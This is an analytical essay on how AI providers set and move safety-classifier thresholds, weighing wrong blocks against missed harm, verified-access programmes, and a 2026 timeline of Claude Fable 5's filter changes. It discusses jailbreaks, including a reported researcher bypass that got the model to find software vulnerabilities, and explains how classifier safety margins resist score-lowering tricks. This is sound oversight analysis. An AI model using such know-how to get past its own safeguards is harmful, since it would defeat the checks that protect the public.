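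| Test set | Share of the response read before the stop | Tokens saved per unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.7% | 90 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 |
| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 |

These savings are large for each harmful response but tiny for a service as a whole, because harmful responses are rare. Yu and colleagues' filter also wrongly stopped an average of 7.41% of safe responses across the five sets, and the table omits the tokens those responses lost.

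This example uses the error rates implied by Li and colleagues' results. A service writes 1,000,000 answers of 500 tokens each, and 100 of them are harmful. The filter stops the harmful answers it detects after 18% of their tokens. It is assumed to stop wrongly flagged benign answers halfway through.

| Setting of k | Harmful answers stopped | Benign answers lost | Tokens saved on harmful answers | Tokens saved on benign answers |
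|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99 | 150,000 | 41,000 | 37.5 million |
| Lenient | 91 | 15,000 | 37,000 | 3.75 million |

Under either setting, at least 99% of the saved tokens come from benign answers that the filter should not have stopped. The strict setting saves 7.5% of all output tokens, of which stopping harmful answers contributes less than 0.01 percentage points. The filter would probably make fewer wrong stops in ordinary traffic, because more than a third of the benign responses in Li and colleagues' dataset answered harmful prompts. But the false-positive rate would have to fall below about 0.02% before harmful answers made up half of the saving.

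The strict setting stops 8 more harmful answers than the lenient one, but it also wrongly blocks 135,000 more benign answers, or about 17,000 for each extra harmful answer stopped. At the losses assumed earlier, $2 for a wrong block and $10,000 for a harmful answer, stopping one harmful answer justifies at most 5,000 wrong blocks, so the lenient setting is better.

The computing saving is too small to change that if whoever sets the threshold cares about users. At Claude Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, the extra 34 million tokens are worth about $1,700, or 1.25 cents for each benign answer lost. The saving disappears if half of the affected users ask again and get a full answer, because each retry uses twice as many tokens as the stop saved. A filter that adds 12% to the computing cost, as Qwen3Guard did in Guan and colleagues' comparison, would cost more than the strict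 setting saves. With a nearly free probe, a provider that ignored its users' losses could still save a little money by stopping too many answers.

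## Deciding who may move the threshold

A request often passes through several filters, which different parties may control. The model's developer runs its own, the cloud platform that hosts the model may offer others, and the business that builds an application can add more. The user gets the main model's full answer only if every filter lets the request through. Any party can therefore make the overall check stricter, but only the party that controls a filter can loosen that filter. If a hospital turns off every filter it controls, its questions must still pass the developer's biology filter.

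### Filters that only the developer can loosen

Developers keep control of the filters for weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic said it launched Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A biologist who disagreed with that choice could only wait for Anthropic to improve the filter or open a programme for approved researchers.

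There are good reasons for the developer to make this decision. It tests what the model can do, and it sees attacks on all its customers, while each customer sees only its own traffic. It can also react quickly. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the company can often adjust its classifiers to stop a new jailbreak within 1 to 10 days. A customer choosing its own threshold would also have little reason to consider the victims of a biological weapon, who would mostly be people it has no dealings with. However, the developer knows little about how much a wrong block harms a particular user, and it may save computing each time it wrongly blocks a request.

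OpenAI applies a further threshold to a customer's overall traffic. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models if suspicious activity "exceeds defined thresholds". The documentation gives no values and doesn't specify whether the thresholds are counts of flagged requests or shares of traffic. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of benign requests, an honest customer that sends 1,000,000 requests a week would collect 1,000 wrong flags, and one that sends 10,000 would collect 10. A limit of 100 flags a week would suspend the large customer every week but not the small one. A limit on the share of flagged requests would treat them alike, but an attacker inside the large customer could send 500 harmful requests and raise its share by only 0.05 percentage points.

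Customers control how far a suspension reaches by choosing whether to attach a separate identifier to each of their users. With identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without them, it may suspend the whole organisation. OpenAI's appeal instructions refer to a seven-day period, so a business with 500 users could lose up to 3,500 user-days of access over one person's activity, instead of 7. A business that wants access back sooner has to contact support. An individual who thinks a check is mistaken can click a thumbs-down button, but OpenAI warns that this does not immediately lift checks on the account.

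Some customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and responses. For them, OpenAI also blocks individual requests that look suspicious, probably because without stored logs it can't wait for a pattern to emerge and has to act on each request as it arrives. These customers may therefore get more false positives in exchange for their privacy.

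### Filters that the customer can adjust

Cloud platforms let customers decide much more about filters for offensive content and private information. On Amazon's Bedrock service, a customer builds a "guardrail" from several kinds of policy, such as content filters, forbidden topics and word lists. One account can hold many guardrails, so a bank could use a strict one for its public chatbot and a looser one for staff who investigate fraud. A guardrail can also mask sensitive details in a response instead of blocking all of it.

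The customer applies a guardrail by referring to it in calls to the model. Google's filters, which have a separate threshold for each category of harm, are also off by default on its newer models, so customers of both services have to turn on this layer of filtering if they want it.

Letting the customer move the threshold makes sense for insults and sexual content. The customer knows whether it is running a homework helper or a game for adults, and it bears a fair share of the losses from both kinds of error because the people affected are mostly its own users, who can complain or leave. It does not bear a fair share of the losses from errors in the filters for weapons and cyberattacks, though it could safely be allowed to make those filters stricter.

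#### When the platform changes the filter

As with OpenAI's moderation service, the error rates of an AWS guardrail can change while the customer's settings stay the same. AWS periodically updates the underlying models, automatically, to add functions and counter new kinds of attack, and it recommends that customers keep testing their guardrails.

Suppose a bank's chatbot handles 50,000 benign requests a day and its guardrail wrongly blocks 0.2% of them, or 100. After an update, the same settings might wrongly block 0.5%, or 250, and the bank's records would show no change in configuration. The update might instead reduce wrong blocks but miss more harmful content. That would be harder to notice, because users rarely complain about answers they should not have received.

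The bank can detect such changes by regularly running a fixed set of test prompts. With 5,000 benign prompts, wrong blocks would rise from about 10 to 25. Because the prompts stay the same, a changed verdict points to a change in the filter rather than in traffic. The test set also needs harmful prompts to show whether the number that the filter misses has changed.

Automatic updates protect customers who would never install them themselves, and a filter that never changed would leave everyone exposed to new attacks. But automatic updates also give the platform power over a threshold that customers appear to control. If customers could run the old and new versions side by side for a period, they could adjust their settings before switching and still keep most of the protection.

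### A second threshold for verified users

Verified access is looser filtering for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. In 2025, Anthropic vetted some users by hand and gave them models without its real-time weapons classifiers. Its newer programmes loosen the filters by degrees.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. The general public gets Fable, which has strict filters, and approved users can get Mythos. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's filters intervened. The gap would be far larger for someone who works only on the filtered subjects.

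For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
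| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants for the higher levels must provide more evidence. If a small testing firm has no recognised credential, such as a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued software flaw, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the Specialized level.

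Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every level, and warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work. Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology filters in place. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic says, gives life science professionals safeguards "more permissive for biology-related work".

OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak Access, which has two levels, Blue and Red. It offers approved users "reduced refusals on supported models". OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends that most businesses start with Blue, which is for defending their own systems. Red requires separate approval. Individual applicants must be at least 18, and OpenAI weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity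 ecosystem". In terms of the earlier decision rule, that last criterion favours people for whom a wrong block does the most damage. For biology, OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* describes giving more detailed answers on dual-use subjects to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

#### How verification changes the right threshold

Verification can justify a looser filter because harmful requests should be rarer among people the provider has checked, and because a professional usually loses more from a wrong block. The table applies the earlier correction for rare harm and sets H, the loss from a harmful answer, at $10,000. The score is on the scale of a filter calibrated on a test set in which half the requests are harmful. All the figures are invented.

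| Group | Share of requests that are harmful | Loss from a wrong block, F | Score at which to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 in 10,000 | $2 | 0.67 |
| Verified users | 1 in 100,000 | $2 | 0.95 |
| Verified users | 1 in 100,000 | $20 | 0.995 |
| Verified users, with some stolen accounts | 1 in 2,000 | $20 | 0.80 |
| Verified users, with some stolen accounts | 1 in 2,000 | $2 | 0.29 |

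In the last two rows, attackers have taken over one verified account in 1,000, and half of the requests they send are harmful. This makes harmful requests five times as common among verified users as among the general public. If a wrong block harmed verified users no more than anyone else, the provider should then filter them more strictly than the public. Attackers have good reason to steal verified accounts because these accounts have the loosest filters. Anthropic considered misuse of exemptions unlikely in 2025, but it also paid outside firms to look for leaked keys from exempt organisations.

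This helps explain the programmes' security rules. For Defense access, Anthropic requires organisations to use multi-factor authentication and to replace, at least every seven days, the keys that give software access to the model. From December 15, 2026, it will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. OpenAI lists hardware security keys among the things individual users should check. Before using its GPT-6 Cyber model, organisations must list the network addresses from which they will send requests.

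A provider should also limit what an approved user may do, because an identity check gives little information about a new purpose the user might have. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email from September, before the three levels existed, restricts the looser filtering to a single organisation and the use cases in the application. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or revoke the approval if activity falls outside those uses.

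#### Objections from people who have to apply

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. It found one with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to the approval process, which meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. GLM 5.3, a freely available model, eventually confirmed the problem, helped fix it and checked the fix.

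A two-day wait is a serious drawback when attackers are already using a flaw, even though it is quick for a manual review. Rejected applicants have to wait seven days to reapply. Anthropic says that nobody needs the programme to review code or patch known problems, so this may have been a false positive on work that its filters are supposed to permit. One person's account can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that the filter can drive away a paying customer whose request was benign.

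Anthropic has tried to limit the risk of collecting identity documents. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, holds the document and the selfie. Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy or store the images. A breach at Persona could still expose them, and a person who wants to remain anonymous has no other way to qualify.

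The objection about data retention is partly out of date. Anthropic requires retention by default to watch for misuse, but it now lets organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models keep that exemption for internal security work. Other applicants have to accept retention. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

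techtipsy's broader argument is that criminals don't apply for approval, because they can use models without safeguards. This is strongest for ordinary attacks that such models can already carry out, because H is then low. It is much weaker for attacks that only the most capable models can assist. Confirming a simple flaw in a web product is probably closer to the first kind, so the example supports a narrower filter better than it supports having none.

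#### The power to choose the defenders

Verified access also gives AI companies influence over who can compete in security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls selective access a new power center, because the companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own security products. Anthropic's Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's suite scans code and prepares patches.

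An approved security firm still cannot pass its access on freely. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product. It accepts services in which the firm's staff use the model and deliver finished work, but not yet products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI does not let organisations extend Trusted Access to customers or third parties. These limits have a clear safety reason, since neither company has checked those customers, but they also keep rivals from selling direct access to the loosened models. Publishing the reasons for rejections would help outsiders judge whether a company was protecting the public or its own business.

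Computing cost gives the provider another reason to hesitate. If half of a security firm's requests go to a fallback model that costs half as much to run, the average request costs three quarters as much as one answered by the main model. Sending them all to the main model raises the computing cost by a third. A provider that charges by the token can recover the increase, but one with flat subscriptions or too few machines may prefer to approve slowly. Anthropic limits this exposure on its Max and Ultra subscriptions, where Mythos and Fable models together can use no more than half of the weekly allowance before the user has to pay extra or switch models.

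### Leaving the logs and the review with the customer

Once the developer has approved an organisation, the organisation decides which of its people get the looser filters. Under Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an administrator assigns access to individual workspaces. If the number of users exceeds the limit, the assigned workspaces lose access until the number falls back within it. With a Team subscription, everyone in the organisation gets the looser filters.

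Anthropic has also designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an arrangement for large customers that divides up the monitoring done after a request. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic wants stored data because a serious attack can spread over many sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it would miss the pattern. Many regulated businesses, however, cannot easily let an outside company keep or read their conversations.

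Under the new arrangement, customers can keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, encrypted with keys they control. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read the material. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider charges for storage. The Stack points out in *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* that customers still have to store data that Anthropic can monitor, and that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

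The customer gains control over its data and the response to a flag, but not over the filter that blocks requests. Anthropic says that none of these options changes how the model behaves. Anthropic also runs the detection, so it still decides what counts as suspicious.

The customer's staff are probably better than Anthropic's at clearing false positives, because they can ask a colleague whether a test was authorised. But they also have to do the reviewing. If the monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of conversations, the rate at which Anthropic tested its self-assessment method, a company with 100,000 conversations a day would have to review about 1,000 wrong flags daily. Looking for patterns across accounts should reduce that number considerably.

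Customer review works best when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials. It works badly if the people who receive the flags are involved in the misuse, or if the company would rather not know about it. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens when a customer ignores a flag. Anthropic developed the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that this was a self-selected group of large buyers. Small firms and individual researchers may care more about getting access than about who holds the encryption keys.

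The arrangement has also affected who can get verified access. Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flags that Anthropic requires by default, so only organisations with a retention exemption can use the cyber programme there. Anthropic planned to make Enterprise Frontier Safeguards broadly available in the autumn of 2026, but it was still listed as forthcoming on the page for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Until then, two equally trustworthy security teams could face different filters because they buy the same model through different clouds.

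### Who decides inside the company

The threshold at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI may depend on which team sets it. A safety team responsible for missed attacks and a product team responsible for lost customers would probably choose different thresholds from the same data. A team responsible for computing capacity might prefer a third.

In its account of the biology filter, Anthropic says it consulted experts inside and outside the company when it rewrote the classifier's rules, but it does not name the person or team that approved the new boundary, or say whether anyone could have overruled them. OpenAI's page on cybersecurity checks does not identify who defined the thresholds either.

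Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes such a decision. The company planned to deploy smaller classifiers than the ones testers had attacked in a public challenge, and it set a lower target for false positives in the deployed version. Anthropic acknowledges that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than the test results implied. Smaller classifiers need less computing and a lower target means fewer frustrated users, so the two choices saved money and pleased customers but may have made the system less safe. The choices may well have been right. But the report's discussion of them gives neither the target nor the name of whoever approved it, so an outsider cannot tell whether the people responsible for safety agreed.

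A board could approve limits on both error rates and let the safety team move the threshold within them. Requiring board approval for every change would be impractical because a newly discovered jailbreak may need a response within days. Any change outside the limits would need a second approval from someone who is not responsible for the computing budget, and a written record of the reason and the expected effect on both errors and cost.

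## How the thresholds of Claude Fable 5 were moved between June and November 2026

Anthropic's announcements about Claude Fable 5 describe how strict the filters were at launch and how the company later changed them, usually with a reason and a figure for the effect on users. They don't give numerical thresholds, so an outsider has to infer each threshold change from what the filters block and how often they fire.

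### A strict launch instead of a later one

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It gave Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity filters, to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers, and released Fable 5 to everyone with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a filter fired, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice, though Anthropic had at first planned to hide its measures against AI development work.

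Anthropic had tried to improve the filters in time for launch. In the month before, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. For biology, it settled for a filter that caught almost everything.

That was a large change, because Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it went further because well-resourced groups might use the model for highly risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This skill helps design gene therapies and could also help design dangerous viruses. The loss from a harmful answer, H in the earlier decision rule, had gone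 up, which justifies a lower threshold.

The filter also caught elementary questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch led to a downgrade to Opus. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. The published average, under 5% of sessions, can easily be accurate despite errors like this. If 3% of sessions involved biology or chemistry, the filter could catch all of them and the average could still be under 5%.

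Anthropic defends the broad filter on the grounds that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. During a delay, everyone would have used Opus 4.8 or another existing model. With the broad filter, biologists still got Opus and most other people got Fable 5, so few users were worse off than they would have been with a delay. The argument is good, but it justifies the broad filter only for as long as a better one takes to build. Letting elementary biology through from the start would have served users better still, and Anthropic took until August to build a filter that could do it.

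The evidence at launch on how much harm the filters missed was encouraging but limited. In tests that involved no attempt to evade the filters, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks when the filters blocked responses outright. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing. One of Anthropic's partners tried harmful single-turn requests with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. Attackers who invent their own techniques or work over many turns are harder to test for.

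### What the safety margin covers

In July, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that its classifiers try to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
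| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, managing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin still catches some |

The safety margin therefore mainly affects low-risk dual-use work, but also some benign work. Anthropic can adjust the margin's size, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

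The margin also protects against jailbreaks. If, to use invented scores, every harmful request scores at least 0.6 and the filter blocks at 0.3, a trick that lowers any score by 0.2 gets some low-risk requests through, but harmful ones still score at least 0.4 and are blocked. With the threshold at 0.6, the same trick would let through every harmful request that had scored below 0.8. Most of the people whose harmless requests are blocked by this margin are defenders and programmers doing ordinary work that scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

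Moving the threshold can't solve the problem with high-risk dual use, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. The difference is whether the system's owner has agreed to the test, which the filter usually can't verify from the text. Anthropic treats the block on this category as temporary because verified access can at least partly confirm that agreement.

The category's boundary also moves, because it depends on what other models can do. If a rival releases a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, finding that kind of flaw becomes low-risk, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed. A filter trained in June may then be too strict by October. Applying the category also requires estimating how hard a flaw is to find, often before anyone has found it.

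### The government steps in

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. For users, this had the same effect as a filter that sends every request to another model.

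Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a commercial model. Every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so Anthropic argued that the same standard would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

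The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives the case for government intervention. Anthropic had decided that the version without safeguards was too dangerous to release publicly. If people can easily bypass Fable 5's safeguards, the public has something close to that version. A government would be expected to respond to a comparable risk from another technology.

The disagreement is about how much the bypass helped an attacker. Anthropic found the same flaws using several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8. The researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tested could produce that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would therefore have gained almost nothing from those answers. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only answers within the safety margin.

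This is good evidence about the answers in the report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that works on simple flaws might also work on difficult ones, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique capabilities. It had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon over about two weeks.

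### Back on July 1 with more false positives

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reports this increase.

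The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is a poor guide to how well the classifier would work against a new one. According to Anthropic, researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because this assessment covers the old safeguards too, it is better evidence for Anthropic's claim that the original filters were good than for the need for a stricter filter.

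Anthropic's choice of the new classifier makes sense once the company's losses include a possible recall. A bypass that gave attackers nothing useful had taken the product off the market for almost three weeks, and another could do so again. If recalls are left out, the classifier looks like a bad trade on Anthropic's own account of the risk, because it mainly stops requests that were probably harmless and wrongly flags more programmers. In the decision rule, H is the setter's own loss, so a credible threat of a recall raises H and lowers the threshold, even if the danger to the public stays the same.

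The government also gained a larger role in testing. Anthropic promised to give official testers early access to its models and their safeguards, and to share new safeguards after significant jailbreaks so that others could test them independently. It did not promise the official testers a say in how many benign requests a filter may block. A government tester who looks only for missed harm will therefore tend to push the filters toward blocking more.

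After the model returned, some users thought it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester found that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### The August biology update

On August 7, just over eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. If it had waited for this filter, the delay it wanted to avoid would have lasted about two months.

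The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", its rules for what to block and allow, with detailed exemptions for benign uses. It generated new training data from these rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

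The size of the reduction indicates how broad the launch filter was. If the new filter still caught all the dual-use requests, they made up at most 15% of the original fallbacks. The other 85% or more were requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later.

This calculation depends on what the 85% measures, which Anthropic has described in two ways. In August, it described the figure as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which it published in September, applies the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If those requests had made up 80% of fallbacks, an 85% cut in them would reduce the total by 68%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions". This third description could include professional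 research.

Anthropic published no miss rate for either filter. A classifier that "generally" fires on harmful research could catch 99% of it or 90%. If the research involves a pathogen that could start an epidemic, that difference matters far more than a minute of a student's time.

### Fable 5.1 and finding vulnerabilities

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and presented its changes to price, data retention and safeguards as a response to customer feedback. It told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber filters. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus models.

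In September, Anthropic allowed much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get in June. In July, it had still planned to block searches for the most complex flaws as a precaution. It also argued in July that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers do from the same information. That argument supports the September change, but it is weaker when many organisations are slow to install patches.

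The model had become more dangerous in the meantime. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. All else being equal, that calls for a stricter filter. Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations, along with automated testing by the security company Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Those tests address whether an attacker can get past the filter, but under the new rule an attacker no longer has to get past it to ask Fable 5.1 to find a flaw.

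The 60% figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's summary describes it as a fall in false positives, but some of the requests that the filter stopped flagging had been correct detections under the July rules. The baseline is "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably included the classifier that had increased false positives in July. A 60% cut would leave interventions 20% below their level at launch if that classifier had doubled them, and 56% below if it had raised them by a tenth.

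The filters still flagged some requests wrongly. Fable 5.1 scored about five points lower than Mythos 5.1 on an agentic coding test, and paddo attributes the gap to cyber filters firing on tasks unrelated to security.

### Fable 5.2 and the pause in November

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, keeps the division between Fable and Mythos. By then Anthropic had expanded both verification programmes, so some professionals whom the filters had blocked in June could apply for an exemption. This moved the threshold only for those professionals.

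Three weeks later, Anthropic made the opposite choice to the one it had made in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had already paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He described the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

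Press coverage tended to confuse this pause with a separate delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay applies to pretraining the next model and is mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The release pause depends on the classifiers, so it could end before or after the pretraining delay.

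In his statement, Amodei didn't specify which error rate was too high. If the only problem had been false positives, Anthropic could have again released a model behind a very broad filter and refined the filter afterwards. Its decision to wait suggests that it was worried about missed harm, which a wider margin might not have reduced enough. Alternatively, a margin wide enough to be safe might have blocked so much ordinary work that the new model was hardly worth releasing.

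Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Many of the first group came from the teams that train its models and run them for customers. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is some evidence that a pause for safety need not frighten investors, though they may have been reacting to something else in the essay.

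### Looser rules or better classifiers

Between June and September, Anthropic changed both the rules about what to block and the classifiers that apply them.

| Change | Rules or margin | Classifier | Effect on flags | Evidence on missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, June 9 | Much wider | New set | Under 5% of sessions flagged | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours |
| Return, July 1 | Stricter in practice | Newly trained | More flags in routine coding | Over 99% of uses of one technique blocked |
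| Biology, August 7 | Narrower | Retrained | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" fires on harmful research |
| Fable 5.1, September 1 | Finding vulnerabilities allowed | More precise, according to Anthropic | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | No critical-severity jailbreak found |

The wider margin at launch is the clearest case of a threshold move, because Anthropic chose to catch more benign requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. In July, it also accepted more of one error to reduce the other, but it did so by training a new classifier. Its diagram of the August update shows the boundary moving towards fewer blocks, and in the accompanying text it says the classifier tells benign and dual-use requests apart more accurately. These descriptions are compatible, because retraining on rewritten rules moves the boundary and may also make the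 classifier more accurate.

The 85% and 60% figures show that users were blocked less often, but not how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from permitting more. Comparing the old and new classifiers' false positives at the same miss rate would separate the two effects.

### Whether computing cost played a part

There is no public evidence that Anthropic set or moved any of these thresholds to save computing. Its stated reasons were safety, an earlier release, the government's concerns and complaints from customers.

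Anthropic had a motive to use the filters for rationing in June, when it was short of capacity. But it had more direct ways to ration Fable 5 and used them openly. It planned to remove the model from its subscription plans. In July it let subscribers use no more than half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after a week they had to buy credits. Limits like these can shift far more work away from a model than a filter that fires in under 5% of sessions. They make it less likely that Anthropic also needed the filters for rationing, but don't rule it out.

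Among the outside accounts, Understanding AI comes closest to linking the thresholds to computing, by mentioning how much cheaper Anthropic's newer filter system is to run. A low running cost makes a broad filter affordable, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would choose to make the filter stricter.

The later changes fit poorly with a plan to save computing, because fewer fallbacks mean more work for the larger model. They could still fit a weaker version of that explanation, in which Anthropic loosened the filters once capacity was less tight or fallbacks saved less. There is some support for this in the pricing of Fable 5.1, for which Anthropic cut the price of reading cached input by 75%, to $0.25 per million tokens. In the earlier example, with 100,000 cached tokens, a 2,000-token answer now costs 12.5 cents on Fable 5.1 and, if Opus 4.8's prices have not changed, 10 cents on Opus.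 The saving per turn falls from 10 cents to 2.5, so a switch to Opus would take 17 further turns to pay for itself, compared with four before.

So if prices track computing costs, Anthropic had much less to gain from fallbacks in long coding sessions when it made them rarer. The timing doesn't show that cost drove the change, since customers' complaints explain it just as well. The July tightening is even harder to attribute to cost, because it followed a government order and targeted the behaviour in the Amazon report.

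## Checking who gains and who pays when a filter fires

When a filter stops a harmless request, the effect on the provider's profits depends on how the customer pays. The provider keeps a monthly subscriber's fee and saves some computing, but it loses a sale if the customer pays by the token. Anyone who suspects a provider of moving a threshold for financial gain should therefore first check how it charges.

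### How prices pull on the threshold

In the threshold rule, m stood for what the setter earns by answering. A provider may also earn something when it refuses, so m needs a fuller definition:

m = earnings from answering − earnings when the filter acts.

As before, a negative m pulls the threshold down and a positive m pulls it up.

The table works this out for a request with 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At list prices, an answer from Claude Fable 5 costs the customer 10 cents, half for the input and half for the output, and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 costs 5 cents. The table also uses two invented assumptions, that computing costs the provider half the list price and that the main model has read the input before the filter acts, as a probe requires. The last column is for a setter who loses 20 cents from a wrong action, apart from the earnings already counted in m.

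| How the customer pays | What the filter does | Earned by answering | Earned when the filter acts | m | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Blocks | −5¢ | −2.5¢ | −2.5¢ | 12.5% lower |
| Flat fee | Falls back, first turn | −5¢ | −5¢ | 0 | no change |
| Flat fee | Falls back, each later turn | −5¢ | −2.5¢ | −2.5¢ | 12.5% lower |
| By the token, refusals free | Blocks | 5¢ | −2.5¢ | +7.5¢ | 37.5% higher |
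| By the token, refusals free | Falls back, first turn | 5¢ | 0 | +5¢ | 25% higher |
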